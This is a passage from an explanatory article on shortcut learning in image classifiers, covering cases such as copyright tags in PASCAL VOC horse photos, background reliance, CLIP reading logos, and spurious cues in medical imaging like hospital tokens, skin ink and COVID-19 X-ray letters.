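| Probability of "horse" from the rest of the image | With the tag | Without the tag |
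|---|---|---|
| 1% | 67% | 0.8% |
| 50% | 99.5% | 44% |
| 99.9% | 99.9995% | 99.9% |

The tag reverses the answer when the rest of the picture is weak evidence against a horse, but has almost no effect when the horse is in plain view. It appears on only about 1 per cent of all the photographs. On nearly every image, a network that relies on the tag can therefore give the same answer as one that ignores it.

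Even so, training rewards using the tag. Without the tag or any other evidence, a classifier would always answer "other" and make 500 errors per 10,000 photographs. Treating every tag as a sign of a horse corrects 100 of those errors and adds nine or ten new ones. A good network has fewer errors left to correct, but its logarithmic loss still falls slightly when the probability it assigns to the correct answer rises from 99.9 to 99.9995 per cent.

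### Why the usual test misses it

Developers usually split one collection of images at random into training and test sets. In the example, about 20 per cent of the test horses therefore have a tag too, and the rule that removed 90 errors per 10,000 training images removes about as many per 10,000 test images, which raises the test score. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, point out that the validation set, which developers use to choose between versions of a model, often contains the same spurious correlations. A version that uses them looks good at that stage too.

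*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) demonstrates the problem with drawings of stars and moons. In the training images, stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. A small network learned to tell them apart and did well on new images with the same arrangement. When the researchers broke the link between shape and position, its accuracy fell to chance. At least three rules fit the original images: the shape of the object, its position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. No test with the original arrangement can show which rule a network uses. Randomising the sizes would expose the pixel-counting rule, but only someone who suspected that rule would think to do it.

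A larger collection from the same source doesn't necessarily help. Geirhos and colleagues observe that even very large datasets contain many opportunities to learn such shortcuts. With ten times as many photographs, the invented collection would contain ten times as many tagged pictures of other things, but the tag would still multiply the odds by 200. A network with many weights may also memorise the exceptions, after which learning a better rule would no longer reduce its training error.

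### Easy cues first

When several cues predict the label, the average error doesn't fully determine which of them a network will use. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) recounts an experiment by Shah and colleagues in which each image joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph. One class paired a 0 with a car and the other paired a 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to get every label right. The networks used only the digit, and replacing the vehicle didn't change their answers. Larger networks also ignored the vehicle, and several standard remedies didn't change this. The 2026 paper reports a method that finds networks that do use the photographs.

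In that experiment both cues were perfect. A network may even prefer the worse of two cues, as Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, found. They distinguish a cue's predictivity, which is how often it indicates the right label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it. Their artificial datasets contained one cue that was right 90 per cent of the time and another that was less reliable but stronger in the input. Because the two cues carried partly separate information, even the best possible classifier would make some use of the weaker predictor. The researchers therefore measured how far each network's reliance exceeded that of the best classifier:

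$$\text{bias} = \text{reliance}_{\text{model}} - \text{reliance}_{\text{optimal}}.$$

Linear models had little bias toward the more available cue, but networks with a nonlinear layer relied on it too much, and deeper networks did so more. In one setting, the favoured cue was right 85 per cent of the time and was 64 times as strong as the more reliable cue.

Hermann and colleagues then used the colours of a circle and a square as the cues. ResNet-18, a common image network, was biased towards the circle's colour when the circle covered more of the image, even when that colour was the less reliable cue. They suggest that networks rely on backgrounds for the same reason, since a background usually covers more pixels than the object. Size can't be the whole explanation, because networks also rely on copyright tags, which are tiny. A tag looks much the same in every photograph, which probably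 makes it easy to extract.

Other work studies the order in which networks learn different cues. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), networks had to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9 when 90 per cent of the first group were red and 90 per cent of the second were green. Colour accounted for more of the variation between images than the digits did, and the paper argues that networks learn such high-variance cues early in training. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a simplified problem in which the true label depends on a combination of inputs, while a spurious cue can be read off directly. It proves that this cue eventually dominates when its correlation with the label is as strong as possible.

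Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain the preference for simple cues by comparing learning with data compression. A learner's total cost is

$$L(h) + L(D \mid h),$$

the length of a description of the rule $h$ plus the length of a description of the labels $D$ once the rule is known. Suppose a rule about the horse's shape takes 5,000 more bits to describe than a rule about the tag, but saves 0.05 bits per photograph. The shape rule becomes cheaper after 100,000 photographs. Kasetty and colleagues found that networks on a partly synthetic benchmark changed features in the order this theory predicts. More data can thus displace a simple cue, provided that the cue makes enough errors in the new data. It can also make a complicated but unreliable cue worth learning, so in some cases the theory favours less data.

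### Spurious correlation, confounder, shortcut and context

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* traces unwanted associations to two sources. Some exist in the world. For example, waterbirds spend more time near water than landbirds do. Others come from how people collect the data. If photographers sign their pictures of waterbirds but not their pictures of landbirds, a signature predicts "waterbird" only in that collection. Such selection effects can occur even when no photograph or label contains an error.

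In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it is coincidental or if an outside variable produces it. The survey's definition for machine learning covers any correlation between the label and a feature irrelevant to the task, however strong it is. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) requires that the feature not predict the label, but this excludes a mark that happens to identify every horse in a dataset. For image classifiers, the most useful definition is an association between a cue and the label that holds in the dataset but isn't part of the task and may not hold in other data.

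A confounder is a common cause of the cue and the label, though many machine-learning papers use the word for the cue itself, which the survey advises against. A shortcut is a decision rule in a trained model that uses a spurious correlation in the data. It works on images from the same source as the training data and fails when the correlation no longer holds. Context is the surroundings that tend to accompany an object, and it may be a legitimate or a spurious cue.

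Three cues that Samek and Müller report from image classifiers show how hard these definitions are to apply. The first is water around boats. No outside variable is needed to explain this association, because people keep boats on water and a picture has water in it because the photographer was photographing a boat. The association still breaks when a boat is on a trailer. A program that sorts holiday photographs could reasonably use the water, but a boatyard's stock-taking program could not.

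Rails under trains are a harder case because nearly every train stands on rails, but most stretches of track are empty most of the time. A collection of labelled photographs doesn't reflect how often track is empty, since people photograph trains far more often than empty track. A classifier that uses rails as evidence of a train may do well on the collection and then label every frame from a camera at a level crossing as containing a train.

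When a hurdle appears beside a horse, the confounder is the show-jumping event that put both in the image. The hurdle is a spurious cue for the label "horse", because horses in a field have no hurdles and athletics tracks have hurdles without horses. If the label were "show jumping", the hurdle would be part of what the classifier should recognise.

### Spurious for what purpose?

Whether each of these cues counts as spurious depends on the task, and Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, found similar variation in how researchers define the term. Of the 287 papers they examined, only 12 used a causal definition. The rest used practical criteria: whether the correlation holds on new data (126 papers), whether it is relevant to the task (104), whether it does harm (80) and whether a human would use it (53). A paper could use more than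 one criterion.

Bell and Wang object in particular to the assumption that backgrounds are irrelevant. One photograph in ImageNet, a large collection with one label per picture, shows a person holding up a fish. The label is "tench", a species of fish, and the person counts as background only because the dataset's 1,000 classes include "tench" but not "angler". Bell and Wang also point out that no rule works on every conceivable collection of images. Requiring correlations to hold "in general" has no definite meaning until someone says where the model will be used.

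One paper concludes that spuriousness "is in the eye of the beholder", but this is true only until someone specifies how the classifier will be used. If it will be used in a particular harbour, someone who knows the harbour can say whether boats there are always afloat, and so whether the correlation between boats and water holds.

### The traffic-sign experiment

Sielemann and colleagues tested what happens to saliency maps when the background is informative to a precisely known degree. They used six datasets of computer-generated traffic signs in 82 classes. Each dataset had 41,000 training images and 49,200 test images. In three of the datasets, each sign stood in its typical surroundings, either urban or natural, and in the other three the surroundings were random. The three datasets of each kind differed in how much the camera angle varied.

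The researchers trained three networks on each dataset: ConvNeXt-Small and ConvNeXt-Tiny, which are fairly modern, and the older ResNet-50. They then computed maps for 16,400 frontal images with typical surroundings. For Kernel SHAP they divided each image into a grid of 49 squares. They measured the share of the positive importance that fell on the sign, so a lower number means more importance on the background. The results for networks trained on frontal views were:

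| Network | Kernel SHAP, random surroundings | Kernel SHAP, typical surroundings | Grad-CAM, random surroundings | Grad-CAM, typical surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Small | 0.659 | 0.633 | 0.547 | 0.587 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.637 | 0.619 | 0.815 | 0.687 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.742 | 0.731 | 0.919 | 0.904 |

Kernel SHAP assigned more importance to the background in all three networks after they were trained on typical surroundings, but this effect reversed for ResNet-50 when the training views varied most. The differences were small, and Grad-CAM showed the opposite effect for ConvNeXt-Small. Camera angle had no consistent influence.

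When the network was trained on signs with random surroundings, the backgrounds contained no information about the class, yet about a third of the positive importance in the ConvNeXt-Small maps fell outside the sign. Finer grids put even less importance on the sign, so the coarse squares don't explain this. One likely reason is that the network has to find the sign's outline. When the researchers trained ConvNeXt-Small on triangular signs alone, where the outline no longer helps tell classes apart, the share of positive importance on the sign rose from 0.583 to 0.657. For circular signs it rose from 0.647 to 0.689, and for rectangular ones from 0.722 to 0.753. Each of these changes is larger than the 0.026 difference between typical and random surroundings. The comparison is imperfect because the single-shape networks also had only 25 classes to learn and fewer training images.

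All the networks were extremely accurate. The figures for ConvNeXt-Small with frontal views, averaged over three training runs, are:

| Training surroundings | Accuracy with random surroundings | Accuracy with typical surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 99.83% | 99.88% |
| Typical | 99.80% | 99.89% |

Training on images with typical surroundings raised accuracy by 0.01 percentage points on test images with typical surroundings, or about five images in 49,200, and lowered it by 0.03 points on test images with random surroundings. The gain is tiny but consistent across networks and camera angles (permutation test, p = 0.0001).

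These results are evidence against treating background importance as a defect in itself. The networks that gave the background more importance usually performed better on roads that follow the traffic code. A reader couldn't tell from the figure of 0.633 alone whether the network had learned about the surroundings, the outline of the sign or both. But the experiment doesn't show that relying on the background is safe. The signs were so easy to recognise that the networks seldom needed other evidence, and random surroundings are a milder test than surroundings that consistently point to the wrong sign.

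### Swapping the backgrounds of photographs

Backgrounds matter much more in ordinary photographs. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) sorted ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and vehicle, and pasted the objects onto other backgrounds. Pasting leaves visible traces, so they compared objects pasted onto a background from another picture of the same class with objects pasted onto a background from a random class. Accuracy was 6 to 14 percentage points lower with random backgrounds for networks trained on all of ImageNet, and 13 to 22 points lower for networks trained on the nine classes. Networks trained on backgrounds alone reached about 40 to 50 per cent accuracy, compared with 11 per cent for guessing.

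The researchers searched for backgrounds that would make a network name the background's class instead of the object's, and found at least one for 87.5 per cent of the objects. This figure describes the worst case. They also report that a network needed the background to classify 35 per cent of the images correctly, but this is probably an overestimate. It includes every image that the network classified correctly with the original background and incorrectly with a random one, and some of those errors may have occurred because the new background was misleading.

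Breaking the association between objects and backgrounds in the training data reduced reliance on backgrounds. A network trained on images with randomly pasted backgrounds was 17.3 percentage points more accurate on such images than one trained on the original photographs, but less accurate on the originals. Training on up to 16 times as many photographs with their natural backgrounds hardly changed the gap in accuracy between images with matching backgrounds and those with random ones.

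Xiao and colleagues found that more accurate networks extracted more information from backgrounds but were less easily misled by them. Backgrounds still mislead classifiers, despite these improvements. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) tested 35 pretrained models on 953,862 composite images, whose objects and backgrounds ranged from compatible to badly mismatched. They measured mismatch by how differently ten classifiers represent the object's class and the class that belongs to the background. Accuracy fell by 9 to 19 points from the closest pairs to the most distant. The average fall was 14.5 points, or 9.9 after the researchers accounted for the size and position of the object and the difficulty of each cut-out and background. With some backgrounds, more often man-made scenes than natural ones, accuracy instead rose with distance.

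The same steady decline didn't appear when mismatch was measured by distance in a dictionary-like hierarchy of word meanings. The models were therefore sensitive to visual relatedness between classes, which may differ from what a person would call an unusual setting. Bersch and colleagues also tested objects on plain or noise backgrounds, where accuracy was 12 to 16 points lower than on the original photographs. The models relied mostly on the object but also used its surroundings.

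Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, make related errors. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that its unmodified model named absent objects in 56 to 65 per cent of test images that contained only the objects' usual surroundings or accompanying cues. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which Gemini-3-Pro reported a teddy bear that wasn't in a picture of friends on a bed, while the smaller Gemini-3-Flash answered correctly. One example can't establish how often this happens, and stronger models have appeared since.

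*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a broader test. The researchers collected 124 misleading cues, such as an umbrella on a sunny day, from questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly, then generated new images with each cue and tried 15 models. OpenAI's o3 answered 50 per cent of the questions about these images correctly, compared with 85 per cent of ordinary questions. Guessing would have scored 41 per cent. The researchers had kept only cues that misled at least one of three other models, so the test shows that o3 shares some of their weaknesses but not how common such errors are in normal use. Training a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, on some of the cues raised its accuracy on unfamiliar ones from 35 to 78 per cent. Its overall performance fell by 14 per cent, which suggests that it had relied on the same shortcuts for some of its correct answers.

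## Documented cases in photographs and medical images

### Horses and a copyright tag

The best-known case of a misplaced highlight comes from PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs for comparing image classifiers. Its 20 classes include horses, boats and aeroplanes. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) compared two classifiers on these photographs. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) re-examined the same two classifiers and gave the fullest account of the case.

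One of the two classifiers was a neural network pretrained on ImageNet, which the researchers trained further on PASCAL VOC photographs. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, which measures edges and texture in small patches of a greyscale copy of the image. It summarises how the patches differ from 256 typical patterns, separately for the whole image, three strips and four quarters. A linear classifier for each class then turns these summaries into a score.

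The two classifiers did about equally well on horses. The Fisher vector classifier had an average precision of 80.5 per cent and the network 81.6, where 100 per cent means that every photograph with a horse got a higher "horse" score than every photograph without one. The gap was much wider when averaged over all 20 classes, with the Fisher vector classifier at 60.0 per cent and the network at 72.1.

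For a photograph of a horse and rider, the network's LRP map highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's map highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a small copyright tag naming the picture's source. The researchers found similar tags at the bottom or bottom left of about 20 per cent of the horse photographs in the collection. Unlike the snow in the well-known husky and wolf classifier, the tags were not planted, and nobody had noticed them when the benchmark was set up.

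The researchers edited the pictures to test whether the classifier relied on the tag. When they cut the tag out of a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised a horse, while the network's answer hardly changed. When they pasted the tag into the corner of a picture of a sports car on a green meadow, the Fisher vector classifier changed its answer from a correct "car" to "horse". The classifier therefore needed the tag to recognise that particular horse, and the tag could also make it answer "horse" when there was no horse in the picture.

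Only about one in five of the horse photographs had the tag, although people who retell the story often say that most did. The classifier must therefore have had other ways of recognising horses to score as well as it did. Lapuschkin and colleagues looked for them with a procedure they call spectral relevance analysis, which computes an LRP map for every image of a class and automatically groups similar maps for a person to inspect. For horses, it found four groups. One highlighted the horse and rider, and another highlighted wooden hurdles and other signs of show jumping. The remaining two highlighted the tag, one in upright photographs and the other in landscape ones.

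The edits demonstrate reliance only for the pictures the researchers edited. The evidence that this reliance was general comes from maps averaged over the whole class, in which the bottom left corner is bright for the Fisher vector classifier but not for the network.

Lapuschkin and colleagues took the name "Clever Hans" for such classifiers from psychology. Clever Hans was a horse that answered sums by pawing the ground. Heise online's *Smart Hans effect* explains that he could tell from his trainer when to stop.

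### Boats on land

The Fisher vector classifier recognised boats mainly by the water beneath them. Its maps highlighted the lower part of the picture and gave negative scores to sails that hid the horizon and to people who blocked the view of the water. Water was a useful cue because nearly all the boats in the collection are afloat.

Lapuschkin and colleagues tested both classifiers on a photograph of a shipwreck on land. The Fisher vector classifier treated the image as strong evidence against "boat" and predicted "aeroplane". The network still treated the outline of the wreck as evidence for a boat. This test is weaker than the one with the tag, because a wreck on land differs from an ordinary boat in more than the missing water. But the result is consistent with the maps, and it shows a difference between the classifiers that is barely visible in their benchmark scores for boats (70.9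 and 77.2 per cent).

To compare the use of context across classes, Bach and colleagues used the rectangles that annotators had drawn around the objects. They calculated

$$\mu = \frac{\text{average relevance per pixel outside the rectangle}}{\text{average relevance per pixel inside the rectangle}}.$$

The ratio was usually higher for the Fisher vector classifier than for the network, and especially high for boats and aeroplanes. It was low for bicycles, cars and motorbikes, probably because all three appear on similar streets, so the street doesn't help tell them apart. For the network, the ratio was relatively high for chairs, dining tables and sofas, which often appear in the same picture. The measure is rough, since a rectangle around a climbing aeroplane also contains a lot of sky.

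Deep networks can also rely on context. The 2019 analysis found that the network Bach and colleagues had studied in 2015 partly recognised aeroplanes by the artificial padding at the edges of the pictures, and Xiao and colleagues found, by swapping backgrounds, that other networks depended strongly on context. Bach and colleagues' conclusion that deep networks base their decisions on the object and ignore its context was therefore too general. Their comparison of the network with the Fisher vector classifier was also uneven. Lapuschkin and colleagues point out that the network had already been trained on ImageNet, which has classes for zebras and for sorrel horses, whereas the Fisher vector classifier had been trained only on the small PASCAL VOC collection. They add that the Fisher vector classifier summarises different areas of the picture separately, which makes it easy to exploit a cue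 that always appears in the same place.

### Watermarks on cartons

ImageNet has a similar flaw. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) report in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* that many of its photographs labelled "carton" carry a watermark in Chinese characters. They added a similar watermark to ImageNet test photographs from every class. Nearly all the modern models they tried became less accurate, and the models tended to predict "carton" more often.

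The affected models included vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and combine information from all of them. The flaw is therefore not limited to classifiers that use Fisher vectors or to convolutional networks.

The shift towards "carton" is better evidence of reliance on the watermark than the loss of accuracy, which could also occur because the writing hides part of the object. This evidence from changed images is especially important because Clark and colleagues questioned in 2026 whether a highlighted watermark shows that the classifier has learned to rely on it.

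### Models trained without labels

In many current classifiers, most of the learning happens before labels are used. Developers first train an encoder on unlabelled or captioned images to turn any picture into a list of numbers. They then train a small classifier on those numbers for each new task. If the numbers mostly describe a spurious cue, every classifier that uses the encoder can end up relying on that cue.

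*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) tests four encoders for learned spurious correlations. CLIP learns to match pictures with their captions, and PubMedCLIP is CLIP trained further on medical images. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to give similar numbers to altered copies of the same picture, such as ones with different cropping or colours.

An encoder has no score for "horse" to explain, so the researchers explained why it treats two images as similar. They measured similarity by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products:

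$$y = \sum_k \Phi_k(x)\,\Phi_k(x'),$$

where $\Phi_k(x)$ is the $k$-th number for image $x$. Their method, BiLRP, computes an LRP map of each number for both images and then combines the two maps:

$$R_{ij} = \sum_k R_i\big(\Phi_k(x)\big)\,R_j\big(\Phi_k(x')\big).$$

BiLRP gives a score to each pair of places, one in each image. Suppose the first number responds to lettering and is 3 for both truck photographs, while the second responds to the truck and is 1 for one photograph and 2 for the other. The similarity is 3 × 3 + 1 × 2 = 11, and BiLRP assigns 9 of it to the pair of places with lettering.

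For two photographs of garbage trucks, CLIP's similarity score came partly from a logo in the lower left corner of both, while the scores from SimCLR and Barlow Twins came from the trucks. For photographs of fish, all three encoders responded to the people in the pictures and hardly at all to the fish. Photographs of a catch usually include the angler, as ImageNet's photographs of tench do.

Kauffmann and colleagues then measured what these habits cost. They trained small classifiers to distinguish eight kinds of truck and tested them again after inserting the logo in every picture. For 16 kinds of fish, they kept only the test pictures with people in them and rebalanced the classes. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

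| Encoder | Trucks, original | Trucks, logo on all | Fish, original | Fish, only with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 |
| Network trained with labels | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 |

The truck test is a proper intervention test, and only CLIP lost much accuracy in it. When the researchers removed the early-layer feature maps that responded most strongly to text, CLIP's accuracy on pictures with the logo rose from 80.5 to 85.0 per cent, and its accuracy on the original pictures did not fall. This is good evidence that text caused the errors.

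The fish test compares different pictures, and those with people may be harder to classify. The network trained with labels lost 2.0 points on them. If the added difficulty lowers every network's score by that much, it leaves 5.5 points of Barlow Twins' loss unexplained, but only 1.6 of SimCLR's and 0.7 of CLIP's.

In the medical example, Kauffmann and colleagues combined chest X-rays of people without COVID-19 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with a GitHub collection of positive and negative cases. A classifier built on PubMedCLIP reached 88.6 per cent accuracy, counting both classes equally. It classified every NIH image in the test set correctly but gave false alarms for 40 per cent of the negative GitHub images, of which there were only 25. For pairs of positive X-rays, BiLRP attributed the similarity to writing on the images. Reliance on writing would explain the false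 alarms, but the comparison between the two sources can't by itself rule out other differences between them as the cause.

Kauffmann and colleagues blame the learning methods more than the data. Captions often mention names and other text visible in a picture, so CLIP benefits from reading it. SimCLR and Barlow Twins have to match different crops of the same photograph, and a person in the middle tends to stay in view. This explanation is plausible, but CLIP was also trained on a different collection of images, so comparing the encoders can't separate the effects of method and data. All the encoders used ResNet-50, a convolutional design from 2015. Evidence on more recent systems comes from other work, such as that of Yang and colleagues, whose misleading cues still caused errors in OpenAI's o3 in 2025.

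The same study examined an industrial inspection program that compared photographs of products with photographs of faultless ones and raised an alarm if the difference was large. Its maps mostly highlighted the real defects, with some importance scattered over the background. A pixel map alone would not have shown why the background mattered, so the researchers divided the scores by frequency as well as by place. They found that the background scores came mainly from very fine detail. When they switched to a better way of shrinking the images, which smooths such detail, the share of defective products that the program missed rose from 4 to 26 per cent. Blurring the images before the program compared them removed nearly all of the loss in overall performance.

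*The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) found Clever Hans effects, at least in some cases, in every inspection model it studied. The 2024 version of *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (2025) nevertheless claims to show them in unsupervised learning "for the first time". The abstract of the 2025 journal version no longer makes this claim.

### Pneumonia and the hospital

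Saliency maps played a smaller part in the medical cases. Researchers usually discovered the problem by testing a model on data from other hospitals or on carefully chosen groups of patients, and some never made a saliency map of the diagnostic model.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 per cent of the images from Mount Sinai in New York, but only 1.2 per cent from the NIH and 1.0 per cent from Indiana. They measured performance by the AUC, the chance that a random image with the disease gets a higher score than a random image without it, which is 0.5 for guessing.

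A network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images together had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two sources, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. It also did worse on each source alone than on the two combined, with an AUC of 0.805 on Mount Sinai images and 0.733 on NIH images.

The mixture is easier because the hospital gives away much of the answer. Take a program that ignores the lungs and gives every Mount Sinai image a higher score than every NIH image. Let $p$ be the share of pneumonia images that come from Mount Sinai and $q$ the share of the other images that come from the NIH. If ties count as half, then

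$$\text{AUC} = pq + \tfrac12\big[p(1-q) + (1-p)q\big] = \frac{p+q}{2}.$$

In the combined Mount Sinai and NIH collection of chest X-rays, a rule that scores each image only by its hospital would detect pneumonia with an AUC of about 0.86. Mount Sinai supplied about 91% of the images with pneumonia, NIH supplied about 80% of the images without it, and the rule's AUC is the average of these two fractions. Zech and colleagues tried this rule on their test images and obtained 0.861.

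That shows only what a network could gain by recognising the hospital. To find out whether networks really do so, the researchers assembled five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital system. They kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5 per cent and changed only how the cases were divided:

| Pneumonia rate at NIH / Mount Sinai | AUC, same hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
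| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the disease in the training data, the better the networks did on images from the same hospitals, but this advantage disappeared on the Indiana images. This is stronger evidence than a single comparison between hospitals because the researchers controlled the correlation themselves. However, the Indiana figures are imprecise because that collection contains only 39 cases of pneumonia.

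The heatmaps in the study by Zech and colleagues are easy to misread because they come from a separate network trained to identify the hospital, not from the pneumonia network. They highlight a metal token that technicians place at the corner of the X-ray to mark the patient's left or right side. The maps show that the token identifies the hospital, but the pneumonia network could have used some other sign of the hospital.

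The network trained to identify the hospital was correct for more than 99.9 per cent of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 squares, an average of 36 squares per image were each enough to identify the source with at least 95 per cent certainty. Covering the token would therefore probably not have hidden which hospital an image came from.

The problem can also arise within a single hospital. Another network identified whether portable X-rays from Mount Sinai came from the wards or the emergency department, with no errors in 6,254 test images. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1 against 32.8 per cent). The researchers noticed the visible differences, such as inverted colours and distinctive text, only when they looked through the images themselves.

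### Hip fractures and the scanner

Some of the same researchers then studied 23,602 hip X-rays from 9,024 patients at Mount Sinai in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019). About 3 per cent of the X-rays showed a fracture. A network trained on everyday photographs turned each X-ray into a list of numbers, and simple models used those numbers to predict 20 facts. The model of scanner was the easiest to predict (AUC 1.00). The AUC was 0.79 for whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority and 0.78 for fracture.

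A patient's symptoms can affect which scanner and waiting list a doctor assigns them to. Someone who has fallen and can't stand may go to a different department, and so a different machine, than someone with an old ache. The fracture model could use such differences to predict fractures without detecting any broken bone.

To test for this, the researchers left the images alone and changed the comparison group. For each of 207 test images with a fracture, they picked an image without one from a patient who was as similar as possible in certain respects:

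| What the two groups had in common | AUC for fracture |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random choice) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| Age, sex, body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| All of these, plus scanner, department, priority and other hospital details | 0.52 |

In the last comparison, the model did no better than chance. Matching patients by age and sex, which is the usual check, would have revealed almost none of the problem.

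Badgeley and colleagues matched all the hospital details at once, so their experiment can't show that the model recognised the scanner in particular, though the case is often described that way. The model may also have had little chance to detect fractures, because the researchers shrank each X-ray to 299 by 299 pixels and kept only ten summary numbers from it. A thin crack could easily be lost in that process.

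An earlier hip-fracture model from Australia, by Gale and colleagues, kept its AUC of 0.99 when Badgeley and colleagues repeated the matching with its results. That model first located the hip joint and then analysed it at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, which removed the edges of the X-ray and preserved fine detail. It was also trained on about twice as many images, with a fracture rate of 12 per cent. However, the Australian data had fewer details to match on, which made the test easier to pass.

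### Ink on the skin

Dermatologists often mark a suspicious mole with violet ink before they remove it. Winkler and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, tested whether the ink affects a network approved as a medical device in Europe. They used three sets of close-up images, each with 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas: one without ink, one with ink around the moles, and one with the ink cropped out.

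The network correctly classified 84.1 per cent of the harmless moles as harmless without ink, 45.8 per cent with ink and 97.2 per cent after cropping. That meant 17 false alarms without ink, 58 with it and 3 after cropping. Healio's *avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images for analysis training* (2019) quotes the researchers' conclusion that the markings raised the melanoma scores and therefore the false-positive rate. Gradient maps also highlighted the ink, but the comparison between the image sets is the main evidence.

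The experiment provides stronger evidence that the network relies on ink than it does about how the network learned to. The likely explanation is that doctors mark the moles that worry them, so ink was more common on melanomas in the training images and the network learned the association. A test on new images can't confirm this.

Winkler and colleagues later found a similar effect with scale bars, the small rulers that some cameras add to an image. Physician's Weekly reports that pasting them onto images did not significantly change how many melanomas the network detected. But with four of the bars, the share of harmless moles it correctly cleared fell to between 0 and 43.9 per cent. The researchers advise against using images with scale bars in such networks unless developers have taken measures against the effect.

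### COVID-19 and the letters on the X-ray

In 2020 several groups reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many of the groups had trained their networks on positive images from one source and negative images from another. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) describes this as close to the worst possible case, because any systematic difference between the sources then predicts the label perfectly.

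The researchers reproduced the approach with 408 positive X-rays, many of them cut from figures in scientific papers, and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. Their network did very well on new images from these sources but lost half its performance on X-rays from hospitals in and around Valencia, Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish images failed in the same way when tested on the first collection, although the researchers had expected fewer problems because the positive and negative Spanish images came from the same region.

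Because a drop in performance can have several causes, DeGrave and colleagues checked some of the alternatives. They found the same drop with simpler networks and when they counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease in it. They then used saliency maps to find out which cues the network might be using.

The maps came from Expected Gradients, a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baseline images instead of using one. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, and often highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, arrows, the edges of the image and the diaphragm. The letters looked different in the two sources, and the arrows appeared only in the positive source.

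The maps had only suggested which features the classifier might be using. To test the letters, the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative X-ray and measured the change in the log odds, the logarithm of the predicted odds of COVID-19. The log odds fell by 5.63 for the positive image, dividing the odds by about 280, and rose by 13.85 for the negative image, multiplying the odds by about a million.

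Pasting anything into an X-ray might change a network's output, so DeGrave and colleagues also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's score as much as the letters did, and only four raised the negative image's score more. With this control, the evidence that the network relied on the letters is much stronger than with the maps alone. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners, where they usually appeared in the positive images, raised the log odds by 6.57. However, the published figures describe individual images, not the average effect.

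The researchers also trained image generators to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. The generators changed the cloudiness of the lungs, which is a real sign of the disease, but also often added or removed letters and altered the borders. The diagnostic networks' predictions usually changed to match. A network trained on these collections could therefore use both medical and non-medical cues.

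A network that relies on a spurious cue can still do well at a new hospital. DeGrave and colleagues found that the patients' position differed between positive and negative images in both collections, so a network could use it in both. Zech and colleagues mention a similar danger with collapsed lungs, because many X-rays that show one also show the tube doctors inserted to treat it. A network that detects the tube may do well in every hospital but miss patients who have not yet been treated.

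Later work supports the diagnosis but narrows it. The 2025 paper *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* notes that a review one year into the pandemic found few X-ray or scan models fit for clinical use, and names shortcuts as a major reason. The 2023 paper *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* examined the image collections themselves. It used networks that respond to one property of an image, such as sharpness, to check whether that property alone could separate positive from negative X-rays. Sharpness and contrast each could in COVIDx, a popular collection assembled by computer scientists, but neither could in three collections assembled by medical professionals.

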